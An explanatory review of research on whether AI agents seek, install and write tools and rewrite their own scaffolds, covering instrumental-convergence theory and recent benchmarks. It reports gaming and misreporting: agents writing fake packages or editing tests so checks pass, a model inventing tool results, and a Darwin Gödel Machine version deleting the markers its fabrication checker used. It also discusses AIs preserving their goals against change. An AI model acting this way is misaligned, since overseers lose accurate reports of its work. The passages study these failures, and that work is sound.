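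Thorstad also objects that a trained agent's values aren't random. He values helping an old lady across the street far more than robbing her, for example. Adding blackmail and murder to his options increases the number of ways to reshuffle his values so that they favour crime, but it doesn't make him any more likely to commit one. Similarly, if training reliably teaches an agent to leave its environment as it found it, the number of possible agents with other values is irrelevant.

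Thorstad mainly argues against the claim that AI systems would seek enough power to disempower humanity. Predicting that an agent will install a program it doesn't need requires a much weaker claim, and he accepts that people pursue money in ordinary amounts. But he also distinguishes between what would help an agent and what the agent will pursue. For example, he says money would help with many of his goals, yet he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it. This distinction applies to small gains too.

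Tarsney's paper partly responds to this sort of scepticism, including Thorstad's earlier paper, *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024). He draws an agent's goals at random, in a way that favours no outcome over another and rules none out. Each option leads to a set of lotteries (probability distributions over outcomes) that the agent could then bring about. He proves that if the set for option A contains everything in the set for option B and more, the agent is more likely to choose A. Installing a free program seems to fit this description, because the agent can always ignore the program afterwards.

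"More likely" can mean only slightly more likely, however. Suppose a program helps with 1% of possible goals and makes no difference to the rest. Agents with those goals install it, and the others are indifferent, so they choose at random. The probability of installation is 0.01 + 0.99/2, or 50.5%. If installing the program has even a tiny downside, the indifferent agents all decline and the probability falls to about 1%. Tarsney has a stronger result for options that expand what an agent can do in every direction. Nearly every agent with random goals chooses these options, even if doing so carries a small enough risk. He suggests that money, energy and computing power come close to qualifying. A large gain in general reasoning might also come close, but a speech recogniser wouldn't.

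Tarsney also proves that no measure of power can rank every pair of options and still predict what such agents choose. If there are ten possible outcomes, one option might let an agent rule out any one of them and leave the other nine equally likely. Another might let it give one outcome a probability of 3/12 and leave each of the others at 1/12. An agent that finds one outcome worthless and the other nine perfect has an expected score of 1 from the first option and 0.92 from the second. An agent that values only one outcome prefers the second option, because its expected score rises from 0.11 to 0.25. Without knowing something about an agent's goals, we therefore can't predict whether it would prefer software that prevents a particular failure or software that makes a rare success more likely. Tarsney expects convergence to be more predictive when an agent has a good chance of near-absolute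 power, a situation far removed from choosing software packages.

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow also imagines a superintelligence with randomly selected desires. He finds that it is biased towards choices that leave less to chance, keep its desires as they are, and preserve options for later. He uses "bias" to mean only that the agent makes such choices more often than it would by picking at random. His starting list of supposedly convergent means includes self-improvement, but he doesn't report a bias towards it. A good tool might well reduce chance or open up options, so his results could indirectly support some acquisition.

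This work supports the view that a capable agent would have a mild tendency to accept free and generally useful capabilities, but it doesn't establish a strong tendency to seek them.

### Costs and limits

Bostrom himself says that intelligence isn't always worth having, and that an agent might prefer less of it if it takes time to acquire or space to store. The sea squirt larva, for example, digests part of its own brain after attaching itself permanently to a rock. An agent with reliable expert advice may also have little use for more knowledge of its own. An agent that can call a stronger model at any time therefore has less reason to make itself stronger.

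A rough version of the cost premise is that an improvement is worth making if

n · g > c + p · d,

where g is the gain from each use, n the expected number of uses, c the one-time cost, p the probability that something goes wrong and d the damage if it does. Leave risk aside for a moment, and suppose a faster transcription program takes 10 minutes to install and saves 30 seconds per file. On 500 recordings it saves 250 minutes, and on 10 recordings it saves 5, which is less than it cost. Omohundro's chess robot has a very large n because it keeps both the algorithm and the wish to win. For an agent that works in a temporary environment and loses everything at the end of the session, n covers only the current job.

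An agent has more reason to acquire resources when doing so has little downside for it. Bostrom describes an agent whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it could keep gathering resources to check the count again and again. Each check is worth less than the last, but the agent has no reason to stop if gathering resources has no downside for it. Adding software often has almost none, because the user pays for the disk space and cleans up afterwards. Whether an agent takes those burdens on the user into account depends mostly on its training.

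### The agent's own alignment problem

The legal scholar Peter Salib thinks self-improvement is much riskier for an AI than Omohundro and Bostrom assumed. In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024), he applies the standard reasons for people to fear a more capable AI to the AI itself. Suppose an AI's developers reward it for making paperclips, and during training it comes to value bending metal into the right shape. It then trains a more capable successor with the same reward. The successor discovers that casting is faster than bending and comes to value casting. The successor is better at making paperclips, but the original wanted metal to be bent, and it now has a stronger rival for the metal. The original couldn't have prevented this by copying its real goals into the successor, because they are spread over billions of weights and it is no better than human researchers at finding them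 there.

Salib considers ways around the problem. An AI might make exact copies of itself, but if each copy values only the metal that it bends, the copies are competitors. It might instead run on faster hardware. Salib considers this relatively safe, but says it might require building a semiconductor factory, which people would probably notice. He adds that an AI running much faster might develop new priorities. He seems too pessimistic about an AI's options, since it could rent more computers, and it might find a faster algorithm that provably gives the same answers as the old one.

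Another objection is that an AI that modifies itself is still the same AI, so it has nothing to fear. Salib replies that the modified version wouldn't want to change back, because it would be protecting its new goals. On this view, an AI has reason to avoid a change that its current goals wouldn't survive, whether or not it would still be the same AI afterward.

Much then depends on the order in which AI systems acquire three abilities: improving themselves, recognising the danger in doing so, and aligning a successor with their own goals. Salib argues that recognising the danger is the easiest and alignment the hardest. An AI would then understand the risk before it could align a successor, and would hold back. He predicts that progress will pause at roughly human-level ability if the decision is left to the AIs. If alignment turned out to be easy, they would have no reason to wait, though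 humans could probably solve it too in that case. Salib accepts that developers may keep building stronger systems whatever the systems prefer, so continued progress in AI doesn't refute him. A more serious difficulty is that almost every AI would have to hold back, since one exception among 100 agents would be enough to produce an improved agent.

Salib is writing about changes that could alter an agent's goals, and most kinds of extension aren't like that:

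- **Installing a library** leaves the agent's weights and instructions alone. Whisper has no goals of its own that could compete with the agent's. The package could contain malicious code, but that is an ordinary security problem.
- **Saving a skill** is nearly as safe, though the model will later read the skill's instructions, and bad ones could send it off in the wrong direction.
- **Editing the scaffold** can go either way. A new rule for summarising transcripts is harmless to the agent's goals. A rewrite of the standing instructions may not be, since much of what a present-day agent pursues is written there.
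- **Replacing or retraining the model** is the case Salib has in mind. Even here an agent has one advantage over his paperclip maker, because it can hand its written instructions to the new model word for word. The new model may still interpret them differently.
- **Changing the improvement procedure** could repeat a mistake in every later change.

Delegating to another agent can be as risky for an AI as being replaced. In one of Salib's examples, a paperclip AI puts a more powerful AI in charge of collecting steel, and the new system begins by dismantling the hardware its creator runs on. If Salib is right, we should expect a capable agent to install libraries freely, avoid retraining itself, and be wary of giving a stronger agent too much control.

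### When an agent would protect its goals

Omohundro knew that self-modification could damage an agent's goals. He concluded that agents would study themselves carefully and write their goals down explicitly before making changes, whereas Salib concludes that they would mostly refrain from modifying themselves. Both assume that an agent wants to keep its present goals. Formal work on self-modifying agents helps identify when this assumption holds.

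*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016) distinguishes two ways an agent can change itself. In both models, part of each action affects the world and part determines what the agent will be like at the next step. In the first model, the agent chooses its next policy, the rule that selects its actions, while its beliefs and its utility function (the scores it gives to outcomes) stay fixed. In the second, it chooses its next utility function, which also changes its policy. The consequences are mostly similar, but some pitfalls appear only when the agent can change its utility function.

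One way to see the danger is to ask which utility function the agent uses to judge a change. Write u₀ for its present function, u₁ for the one it would have afterwards, and h for the future that follows. The agent could judge the change by

E[u₀(h)] or by E[u₁(h)].

An agent whose goal is to produce accurate transcripts might expect a score of 0.8 if it carries on as it is. It could rewrite its goal so that any text at all counts as a perfect transcript. Its transcripts would then be bad, and that future would score perhaps 0.2 by its present goal, u₀, so an agent that judges by u₀ leaves its goal unchanged. An agent that judged the same future by the rewritten goal, u₁, would give it a score of 1 and make the change. An agent therefore protects its goals because it judges the future by its present ones, and an agent with a different design might not do so. Omohundro gives a similar warning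 about a chess robot whose goal is the highest possible number in its register of games won, since it could increase the number without playing chess.

*Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) proves that an agent never chooses to modify its utility function if it judges by its present goals and changes itself only when the change strictly increases value. The paper links this to Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites its utility function only after proving that the rewrite is useful by its present one. The agent can still improve its methods, because a change that produces better transcripts and leaves its utility function alone meets the requirement of a strict increase in value.

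There are exceptions even for agents of this type. Bostrom notes that an agent might adopt the goal of keeping its promises, and let others verify that goal, so that they trust it enough to make a deal. If its utility function is complicated, it might also discard a part that takes up a lot of storage and is unlikely ever to matter.

*A timing problem for instrumental convergence* goes further and denies that rationality requires an agent to preserve its goals. Rationality in this sense requires an agent to take the means to the goals it has, and an agent that gives up a goal no longer has it, so it isn't failing to pursue it. If that is correct, Salib's argument is weaker, because an agent could accept a successor with different goals without being irrational. Gallow does find a tendency for agents to keep their desires, but only a moderate one. The main theoretical reason for an agent not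 to replace itself is therefore uncertain too.

### Training that points the other way

Omohundro argued in 2008 that trying to train an agent to leave its own software alone was hopeless. A system that felt something like nausea when it changed its source code might build another agent to make the changes, or add a new layer of software on top of the old one and modify that. He also expected such a system to treat access restrictions as problems to solve.

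This reply assumes that the aversion is narrow and the desire for improvement remains strong. An agent averse only to editing one file would look for another route, but one that cared about what its operator had agreed to would object to every route for the same reason. Tarsney allows that an agent might dislike seeking power, in which case no goal is certain to draw it towards power. He adds that if we know nothing about an agent, an aversion is no more likely than an attraction, so on balance it might still lean towards power. But we usually know something about how developers trained an agent, and that knowledge should count for more than a result about random goals.

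Thorstad is fairly optimistic about what training can do. He asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, to imagine being a superintelligence whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. He then asked whether it would infect everyone with tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave the right moral reasons. This shows that a model can weigh other values against the goal in a prompt, at least in conversation. It is weaker evidence about an agent that is hours into a job and needs a program it doesn't have, with no one asking about ethics. Hardly any human moral teaching covers installing an extra package, either.

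### Acquisition without any drive

An agent could install a lot of software even if every part of the general argument failed. Developers train agents to finish tasks. When a task needs a missing program, an agent succeeds more often if it installs the program than if it gives up, and training reinforces whatever it did in the successful runs. The agent doesn't need a view about the value of capability in general, or goals that outlast the task. Salib concedes that an AI could improve itself this way while pursuing something else, and his reasons for caution would then influence it only once it understood the danger.

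An AI system that acquires tools only to complete a task can still cause harm. Salib describes a cleaning robot that normally uses a vacuum cleaner but, in a house without one, learns to steal one. The robot steals it only to clean the room, and its training didn't penalize theft enough to prevent this.

An agent can also keep a habit from training after the habit stops being useful. In an experiment that both Salib and Thorstad describe, researchers trained an agent to open chests in a game where each chest required a key. There were always more chests than keys during training, so collecting every key was the best policy. When the researchers then gave the agent a game with twice as many keys as chests, it still collected all the keys before opening the last chest. An agent that practised mostly on tasks with missing software might likewise learn to start every job by installing software.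 This would look like a drive for more capability, but whether the habit carried over would depend on how closely the new task resembled the old ones.

The explanations lead to different predictions:

| Situation | General drive | Acquisition for the task | Overlearned habit |
|---|---|---|---|
| The task needs a missing program | Installs it | Installs it | Installs it |
| A program is useless now but might help later | Installs it if the cost is low | Ignores it | Installs it if the setting resembles training |
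| The agent learns that many more tasks will follow | Acquires more | Changes little | Changes little |
| A stronger model could replace its own | Switches, unless it expects its goals to change | Switches only if the task is too hard otherwise | Switches only if training rewarded switching |
| The operator forbids installation | Looks for a way round if the long-term gain is large | Looks for a way round if it can't finish otherwise | May install anyway, even with nothing to gain |

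Installing what a job requires is consistent with all three, so even thousands of such cases wouldn't be evidence for a general drive. Unnecessary installations would be more informative, but they could still come from habit. In a better test, researchers would offer copies of an agent a program that is useless for the present task, telling some copies that a hundred related tasks will follow and others that this task is the last. An agent with a general drive should take the program more often when it expects more tasks, provided that it will still have the program and some interest in doing those tasks well.

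## Finding, installing and writing tools

A test of whether an agent would acquire software on its own only works if the agent can get a program running, which usually takes more than one command. The agent has to notice that it lacks a tool, search for candidates and choose one. It then has to install the tool, read enough of the documentation to use it, and test it on the actual job. *The Evolution of Tool Use in LLM Agents* (2026) describes a similar cycle in which the agent writes the missing tool itself and keeps it for later tasks.

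Small failure rates add up over a sequence like this. An agent that has a 95% chance of success at each of the six steps and never retries would end up with a working tool about 74% of the time. An agent that notices its failures and tries again can do much better.

### Where agents get tools

The oldest source of new software is the package manager, a program such as pip that downloads a named package from a registry, along with any packages it depends on.

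The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in November 2024, is a common format for connecting agents to services. According to *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026), it replaces separate custom connectors for each tool with a single shared interface. For example, a company that runs a calendar can set up an MCP server. The agent's scaffold gets a list of tools from the server, including each tool's name, description and expected inputs, and forwards the model's requests to the server. The calendar software can stay on the company's computers, so the agent can use it without installing it.

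A list of thousands of tools would fill much of a model's context window. *Semantic Tool Discovery for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a way to give the model only the few tools closest in meaning to the user's request. Software converts the request and each tool description into lists of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers, and picks the tools whose numbers are closest to the request's. This works best when the tools on a server do clearly different things.

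Skill libraries have grown very quickly. In *SkillsBench*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) counted about 37,000 skills in January 2026 and about 2 million a few months later, though the larger figure can count a skill more than once if several sources list it. About 60% of the skills they could download consisted of a single instruction file. Average quality was mediocre, at 6.2 on their 12-point scale.

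OpenClaw, the assistant built on Pi, can install skills from a public marketplace or change its own code. By May 2026 it was the sixth most popular project on the code-sharing site GitHub, according to *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026). The second most downloaded skill on its marketplace, ClawHub, was "Find Skills", which lets an agent find and add further skills as needed, and which *VeriGrey* (2026) describes as a security risk. *SkillNet* (2026) presents a similar add-on. Before an unfamiliar task, the agent searches a skill repository, downloads whatever matches and reads the instructions. Afterwards, it saves successful work as new skills. With both add-ons, a person has decided in advance that the agent may extend itself, and the agent decides when and how.

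### Noticing, searching and choosing

In *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?*, Cheng, Cai and colleagues (2026) tested whether models notice that a tool is missing. They had three strong models solve tasks with a fixed set of tools, identified the tools that every successful run had used, and removed them. They then gave nine models the resulting 1,036 tasks and told them to judge whether each was feasible before starting, and to stop if it wasn't. GPT-5.5 did best but still went ahead with 23.5% of the impossible tasks. The worst, a small Qwen3.5 model, went ahead with 73.9%. Splitting the work between a planner and an executor reduced the average rate from 54.6% to 17.5%.

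These models had explicit instructions to check, so an agent that has to think of checking on its own might do worse. But the test is harder than ordinary computer work in one respect, because in ordinary work an agent that carries on without a program it needs will usually get an error message naming the program, and can then install it.

Searching is harder when the agent doesn't know the name of what it needs. In *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild*, Liu, Ji and colleagues (2026) collected 34,198 real skills, added the ones people had written for SkillsBench tasks, and measured how many of the right skills appeared in the top five search results. A single search using the task description found 47%. Claude Opus 4.6 found 65.5% when it could rephrase its queries and inspect the candidates, but only 26.6% when limited to keyword search.

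They then measured how often agents completed the tasks as conditions became more realistic. Kimi K2.5 and Qwen3.5 are open-weight models from Chinese companies.

| Skills available to the agent | Claude Opus 4.6 | Kimi K2.5 | Qwen3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The right skills, with instructions to load them | 55.4% | 38.5% | 41.2% |
| The right skills, loaded or not as the agent chooses | 51.2% | 38.9% | 31.6% |
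| Whatever it finds in a collection that includes the right skills | 40.1% | 33.5% | 26.7% |
| Whatever it finds in a collection without them | 38.4% | 19.8% | 19.7% |
| None | 35.4% | 21.8% | 20.5% |

Having to choose which skills to load hurt Claude more than one might expect. With the right skills in its environment, it loaded all of them in only 49% of runs, and this fell to 31% when the researchers added irrelevant skills. Kimi loaded skills far more often but benefited little. When the collection lacked the right skills, Kimi and Qwen did slightly worse than with no skills at all, probably because they put effort into following unhelpful instructions. Claude loaded a skill in only 16% of runs in that condition.

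Tools also change after an agent has learned to use them. *Δτ-Bench* (Qiao, Pan and colleagues, 2026) simulates services whose owners keep revising them, across 42 domains. Over six versions, tools are renamed, split, merged or removed. Every task remains possible, but some of the descriptions are incomplete or out of date. GPT-5.5 running in Codex had the best success rate, 42.3%, compared with 31.7% for GPT-5.5 without Codex. With Codex, it found 90% of the tools on the most efficient route to each goal, but only 20% of the tools it retrieved were on that route. The 20% figure slightly understates how many of the retrieved tools were useful, because a tool that would also have done the job counts as irrelevant if a shorter route exists. Even when the agent succeeded, its efficiency averaged only about 64%, where 100% means making no more tool calls than the best known route.

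Long jobs are still hard for AI systems when the tools are supplied. Toolathlon is a benchmark of such jobs, with 604 tools across 32 applications, including Google Calendar and Notion. In June 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 ranked first in LLM Stats' *Toolathlon* ranking with 59.9%, and the 20 models listed averaged about 40%. Newer models have come out since, and the best score is probably higher now.

### Installing a program and checking that it works

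Whisper is easy to install, but research software often isn't, because it depends on particular versions of Python packages, system libraries and graphics drivers that may no longer work together. *DeployBench* (2026) calls this a bottleneck for agents. Among the 100 Python projects in *SetupX* (2026), lark needs almost no other software and installs easily, while acme needs large machine learning packages in versions that match exactly, and an agent failed to set it up even after several attempts.

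*Terminal Agents* (2026) describes two failed installations in detail. In the first, an agent had to build OpenCV, a large image-processing library, and then install the package pymagsac. It repeatedly rebuilt OpenCV and updated its components, and 38.5% of its setup commands ended in errors. It ran no checks near the end, and the final test couldn't find pymagsac. In the second, the agent kept changing download settings and timeouts and clearing caches without fixing the underlying problem, and only 19% of its recovery attempts worked. These are only two cases, but such problems are familiar to people who install scientific software.

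Agents do quite well overall at setting up software. *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents* (Matter, 2026) reports that SetupX, which keeps a record of past repairs and can return to saved states, set up 92% of its 100 projects, against 73% for Claude Code. A larger problem is that agents often fail to determine whether they have succeeded. In SetupX's comparison of methods for checking an installation, 90% of projects passed an automated inspection for missing packages, but only 38% passed when the packages had to load. In DeployBench, where a hidden test checks whether the software can run an experiment from the original research paper, 102 of the 181 recorded failures happened because the agent stopped too early, after checks that didn't fully cover the task.

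In a student project at Uppsala University, Matter tested what agents do when a package is missing. When he removed components that were still publicly available, SetupX found and restored them in all three cases. He then built small projects that needed a package the agent couldn't legitimately obtain, for instance because it was on a private server and the agent had no password. The projects' tests could pass only if the agent wrote a fake replacement for the package or changed the tests.

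With Qwen3.5 Plus as the model, SetupX ended with a fake in all 16 runs where its instructions didn't forbid it. An explicit rule against faking helped, but 15 of 24 runs still ended with a fake. In a simpler agent that combined a direct rule with a clear way to stop and report the problem, neither Qwen3.5 Plus nor GPT-5.6 Luna faked anything in 16 runs. The samples are small and mostly involve one model. Still, an agent's report that it has installed something is weak evidence that it has gained the ability, and passing tests may not be conclusive either if the agent could have written code to get around them.

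A working tool may add less than it seems to. *With Tools or Because of Tools?* (2026) tested two agents that handle both images and text on four families of tasks, with and without their tools. It found little evidence that the tools consistently let the agents solve more problems. The agents often called a tool on problems they could solve without it, and the tool's output often failed to correct a wrong answer. Counting tool calls is therefore a poor way to measure what an agent has gained. These findings may not apply to the strongest current models, or to jobs like transcription that a text-only agent can't do at all.

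### Tools that agents write during a task

Agents have been writing and keeping tools since at least 2023. Voyager, an agent that played Minecraft, saved working programs in a skill library and reused them in later tasks. In *Large Language Models as Tool Makers*, from the same year, a stronger model wrote small programs that a cheaper model could use. Liu, Ji and colleagues cite both among the precursors of today's skills.

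A more recent and much better-tested example is Live-SWE-agent, which writes tools for itself while repairing software. In *Live-SWE-agent*, Xia, Wang and colleagues (2025) started with an agent of about 100 lines of code that could only run shell commands. They added opening instructions on how to create a tool, which can be any script that helps with the current problem, and a short message after every step that prompts the agent to reflect on whether a new tool would help.

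Some of the resulting tools are improved versions of ordinary commands. The standard command for replacing text in a file gives no warning if the text isn't there, so a failed edit can go unnoticed. One of the agent's own editing tools prints a warning in that case. Other tools are specific to a problem, such as a script that displays the contents of files in MARC, a format for library catalogue records.

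On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems, the additions raised the success rate of all four models that Xia and colleagues tested:

| Model | Simple agent | With tool writing | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Mini | 59.8% | 63.0% | 3.2 |
| GPT-5 | 65.0% | 68.4% | 3.4 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 70.6% | 75.4% | 4.8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 74.2% | 77.4% | 3.2 |

The cost per problem hardly changed for most of them. On SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark, Claude 4.5 Sonnet solved 45.8% of problems with tools it wrote itself. It solved 43.6% when it ran in an agent with human-designed tools, a program of nearly 7,000 lines.

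Xia and colleagues also tested which change mattered, using 50 of the problems. Claude 4.5 Sonnet solved 62% without tool writing, 64% with only the opening instructions, and 76% with both the instructions and the reminder after each step. The reminder only slightly increased the number of tools it wrote, from 2.9 to 3.3 per problem. Xia and colleagues think the reminder made the tools more useful. Pausing to reflect may instead help by itself, which the comparison can't rule out because it includes no agent that reflects without writing tools. With only 50 problems, the 12-point gain is also a difference of just six problems.

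The paper concludes that stronger models benefit more. The results on the 50 problems seem to support this. GPT-5 Nano, a very small model, fell from 44% to 14% because it didn't understand the purpose of the tools and often got stuck in a loop. But on all 500 problems, GPT-5 Mini gained about as much as Gemini 3 Pro. Writing tools seems to help only models above a certain level of ability, and above that level it is unclear whether stronger models benefit more. All of these models are at least a year old.

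The agent received a suggestion at the start to make tools and a reminder after every step, so these results measure its ability to make tools rather than its tendency to make them unprompted.

### Skills written by people and by agents

Li and colleagues built SkillsBench to measure how much skills help. Its 87 tasks cover areas from finance to natural science, and most would take a human specialist more than an hour. Each task comes with skills prepared by people, which can explain a method or a file format but aren't allowed to contain the answer. Across 18 combinations of model and scaffold, these skills raised the average success rate from 33.9% to 50.5%.

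The gains were largest in fields where a model is least likely to know the procedure already. They were 28.8 points in natural science, compared with 11.6 in software engineering. On a task that involved identifying rivers at risk of flooding, agents without skills mostly improvised their own statistics and succeeded 1.9% of the time. A skill that named the US Geological Survey's standard method and showed how to run it raised this to 68.5%. Short skills worked better than exhaustive ones, and the five tasks with the longest documentation showed almost no gain.

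The researchers also had three agents write their own skills. In one session, the agent read the task and wrote the skills, with instructions not to solve the task directly. In a fresh session, it then attempted the task with only those skills.

| Agent | No skills | Skills it wrote | Skills people wrote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Opus 4.7 | 43.0% | 34.9% | 61.2% |
| Codex with GPT-5.5 | 46.8% | 35.5% | 66.5% |
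| Gemini CLI with Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.0% | 24.5% | 60.8% |

All three did worse with their own skills than with none. In an earlier version of the benchmark, models also did worse with their own skills, but by only 1.3 points on average, according to *SoK* (2026), a review of research on skills. The two figures aren't directly comparable because the tasks have changed between versions. *Evolve Where It Matters* (2026) counts 79 tasks in common between the current set and an earlier set of 86, and some of those 79 have also changed.

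Li and colleagues read through a sample of runs and found several problems that have little to do with the quality of the skills, so the failures don't necessarily show that models can't write useful ones. In 10 of the 12 sampled runs with Codex or Gemini CLI, the second session never opened or mentioned the skills. In one Claude Code run, the first session produced a correct solution in a temporary folder, obeyed the instruction not to solve the task, and used up the run writing the skill.

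In one failure, an agent working on a 3D scan task wrote a skill with a confident warning that the measurements were in millimetres. Later sessions followed it without question and got a mass wrong by a factor of 1,000. The benchmark's maintainers later changed the scoring to accept the millimetre reading as well, which makes this a less clear example of failure. The clearest success was also misleading, because the skill, written to fix a web page, listed the exact faulty components and everything the tests would check, making it an answer key for that one page.

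The agents in the experiment also had to write skills before trying the task, whereas people usually write down a procedure after they have made it work. Xia and colleagues argue that an agent can't know which tools it needs until it is some way into a problem, which fits both their result and this one. In a test closer to ordinary practice, Liu, Ji and colleagues had agents retrieve skills, attempt the task, and then rewrite the skills based on that attempt. This raised Claude's success rate from 40.1% to 48.2% when the collection included relevant skills, but the rate went from 38.4% to 37.9% when it didn't. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a general test of command-line work, Claude solved 57.7% of tasks with no skills, 61.4% with retrieved skills and 65.5% with rewritten ones. Part of the gain from rewriting may come from the extra attempt, since the agents without skills had only one.

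The results suggest that current models are fairly good at adapting knowledge they have found and at writing small tools for a specific problem, but much worse at producing expert knowledge they don't have. For example, a model that lacks hydrologists' methods for estimating floods can't write a skill that explains them.

### What limits acquisition now

Liu, Ji and colleagues found that Claude scored 20 points higher with the right skills loaded than with none. When it had to find those skills among 34,000 others, it scored only 4.7 points higher, so having to search and choose removed roughly three quarters of the possible gain. Rewriting the skills after a first attempt brought the gain back up to 12.8 points. But Claude still failed almost 45% of the tasks with the right skills loaded, and better searching wouldn't fix that. Choosing looks like the main obstacle to benefiting from tools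 that other people have made, while the model's own knowledge and judgement matter more for tools the agent writes.

Both limits should ease as models improve. Maintenance may remain a problem for longer, because other people will keep changing the tools however capable the agent is. Qiao and colleagues tested existing methods for learning skills from experience and found that the initial gains didn't consistently last as the tools changed. Their own system, STEWARD, records which skills depend on which tools and revises only the skills affected by a change, which worked better than repeatedly rebuilding the whole library. Better models have a mixed effect on trust, because a more capable agent can read a skill more critically but also has access to more that a bad skill could misuse. As of March 2026, OpenClaw installed skills without checking a digital signature, according to *A Security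 Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (2026), so a malicious skill could be installed the same way as a useful one.

Even a good skill may fall well short of self-improvement. While repairing Open Library, an online book catalogue, Live-SWE-agent wrote a script for reading catalogue records. Xia and colleagues suggest that future versions could save such tools as skills. The script would then pass the persistence test, though it might stop working when Open Library's code changed. Transfer would need testing on new catalogue problems, and the SkillsBench results are a good reason not to assume it. The agent would count as the author because it designed and wrote the script, even though the prompt suggested making tools.

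The copying test gives a less obvious result. The script is a small file that could be copied to an empty computer, but it wouldn't run there without a network connection or the part of Open Library's code that it calls to read the records. Like the transcription script, it fails the recursion test. A skill for writing skills could pass that test. Anthropic publishes one called skill-creator, which the agents in SkillsBench used to write their skills, but they were told to use it exactly as Anthropic supplied it.

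## Rewriting the program that runs the agent

A change to the scaffold, the program that runs the agent, can affect everything the agent does afterwards, whereas a script for reading library catalogue records only helps an agent that has such records to read. Scaffolds are ordinary software, so an agent that can repair other people's code may be able to repair its own scaffold.

Most systems that do this use the same loop, which Shah and Kathrotia divide into four stages: diagnose failures, propose edits, validate them, and deploy the ones that pass. Suppose the agent with 500 recordings often stops after 480 and reports success. A model finds this pattern in the logs of several runs and edits the control logic so that the agent can't finish while transcripts are missing. The system then tests the edited agent on a set of tasks and keeps the edit only if the score rises. The weights stay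 the same throughout.

The diagnosis has to separate faults in the scaffold from gaps in the model's ability. If the model worked out the right correction but the editing tool rejected it, the fault is in the scaffold. A new scaffold probably won't help if every command ran properly and every attempt still got the answer wrong.

### Proof and trial

Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, proposed in 2003, is a much stricter version of this idea because it needs a mathematical proof that each rewrite is beneficial before making it. Zhang, Hu and colleagues argue in *Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025) that such a proof is impossible in practice for most changes to a real AI system. For example, a new testing tool that helps a coding agent in one setup may confuse it in another. A proof that the tool helps would have to cover how a neural network with billions of weights reacts to it.

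Their alternative is to make the change and measure the result. This is far easier, but a test score is only evidence about the tasks in the test, and luck can raise it. An agent that solves half of all tasks in the long run will typically score about 7 percentage points too high or too low on a sample of 50. A system that generates many versions and keeps the highest scorer will therefore tend to pick one whose score is too high.

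### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Zhang and colleagues started with a simple coding agent running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model. The agent had a command line and an editor that could only display or overwrite whole files. In each of 80 iterations, the system produced one new version of the agent.

A simpler system would always build on its latest version. The Darwin Gödel Machine keeps an archive of every version that runs and can still edit code, which was about half of those it generated. It picks parents from the archive at random, with weights given by

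weight = σ(10(α − 0.5)) · 1/(1 + n),

where α is the share of test tasks the version solves, n is the number of working offspring it already has, and σ is the S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. A version that solves half the tasks and has nine working offspring gets a weight of 0.050. One that solves only 20% and has no offspring gets 0.047, so the system is almost as likely to choose it. This lets the search return to weak versions that might lead somewhere. The ancestors of the best final agent include two that scored lower than their own parents.

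OpenAI's o1 model, rather than the parent itself, diagnosed the parent's failures. It read the log of a failed task, the parent's attempted solution and the benchmark's hidden tests, then proposed one general improvement, which the parent made to its own code. Zhang and colleagues chose o1 because it reasoned better than the other models available, and they see no fundamental obstacle to an agent doing the diagnosis itself. Showing o1 the hidden tests could have leaked answers into the agent's code, but they inspected the changes by hand and found no sign of this.

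The best agent solved 50.0% of the SWE-bench Verified tasks used, up from 20.0%. A separate run used OpenAI's o3-mini to attempt tasks from Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in six languages. The score on the full Polyglot benchmark rose from 14.2% to 30.7%.

One of the most productive changes was a new editing command that replaces an exact piece of text and fails unless that text appears exactly once. The agent also wrote tests for this command. Later versions could view part of a file, make several attempts at a problem, and use a model to choose the best one. The system mostly rediscovered good practice, since human designers had already built similar features into other coding agents.

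Zhang and colleagues also removed parts of the system to measure their contribution. When the original agent, rather than its improved versions, made every edit, the best SWE-bench score was 39.0%. By that measure, 19 of the 30 points came from a fixed editor and an archive. Without the archive, the system reached only 23.0%. The exact differences on SWE-bench are uncertain because the repeat runs they report are on Polyglot, where three runs gave similar results.

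They then tested the evolved scaffolds with other models and on other tasks:

| Test | Starting scaffold | Evolved scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench, switching to o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| SWE-bench, switching to Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| Polyglot, using the scaffold evolved on SWE-bench | 14.2% | 28.9% |
| SWE-bench, using the scaffold evolved on Polyglot | 20.0% | 24.5% |
| Polyglot, switching to Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 32.0% | 33.3% |
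| Polyglot, switching to Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 35.6% | 36.8% |

The SWE-bench scaffold transferred well. The Polyglot scaffold hardly helped the Claude models, although Zhang and colleagues count this as evidence of generality too.

One run on SWE-bench took about two weeks and cost about $22,000. Testing a single version on 60 tasks cost $350, so most of the money probably went to testing.

### Gaming a check on fabricated tool use

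In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues used the system to reduce a form of dishonesty. When the context gets very long, Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes writes a tool request and an invented result as ordinary text, without running the tool. In one log, it reported that six tests had passed when it had run none.

They scored each version on three tasks, with up to one point for avoiding fabrication and a second for using tools in every call to the model. The agent's code inserted special markers into the log whenever a tool really ran, and the checker counted it as fabrication if the markers appeared in the model's own text. The agents were told not to change the markers and couldn't see the checking code.

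One version scored 1.67 by legitimate means. Another got a perfect 2.0 after only two changes, but it had removed the code that inserted the markers the checker looked for, so the fabrication continued undetected.

This is reward hacking, but the agent may not have meant to cheat. A comment in the new code describes the change as a move to a "structured format", so it could have been careless tidying. Selecting agents by score rewards the change either way. Zhang and colleagues found that gaming was more frequent when agents could read the checking code, which suggests that some of the gaming depended on knowing how the check worked.

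### One agent in both roles

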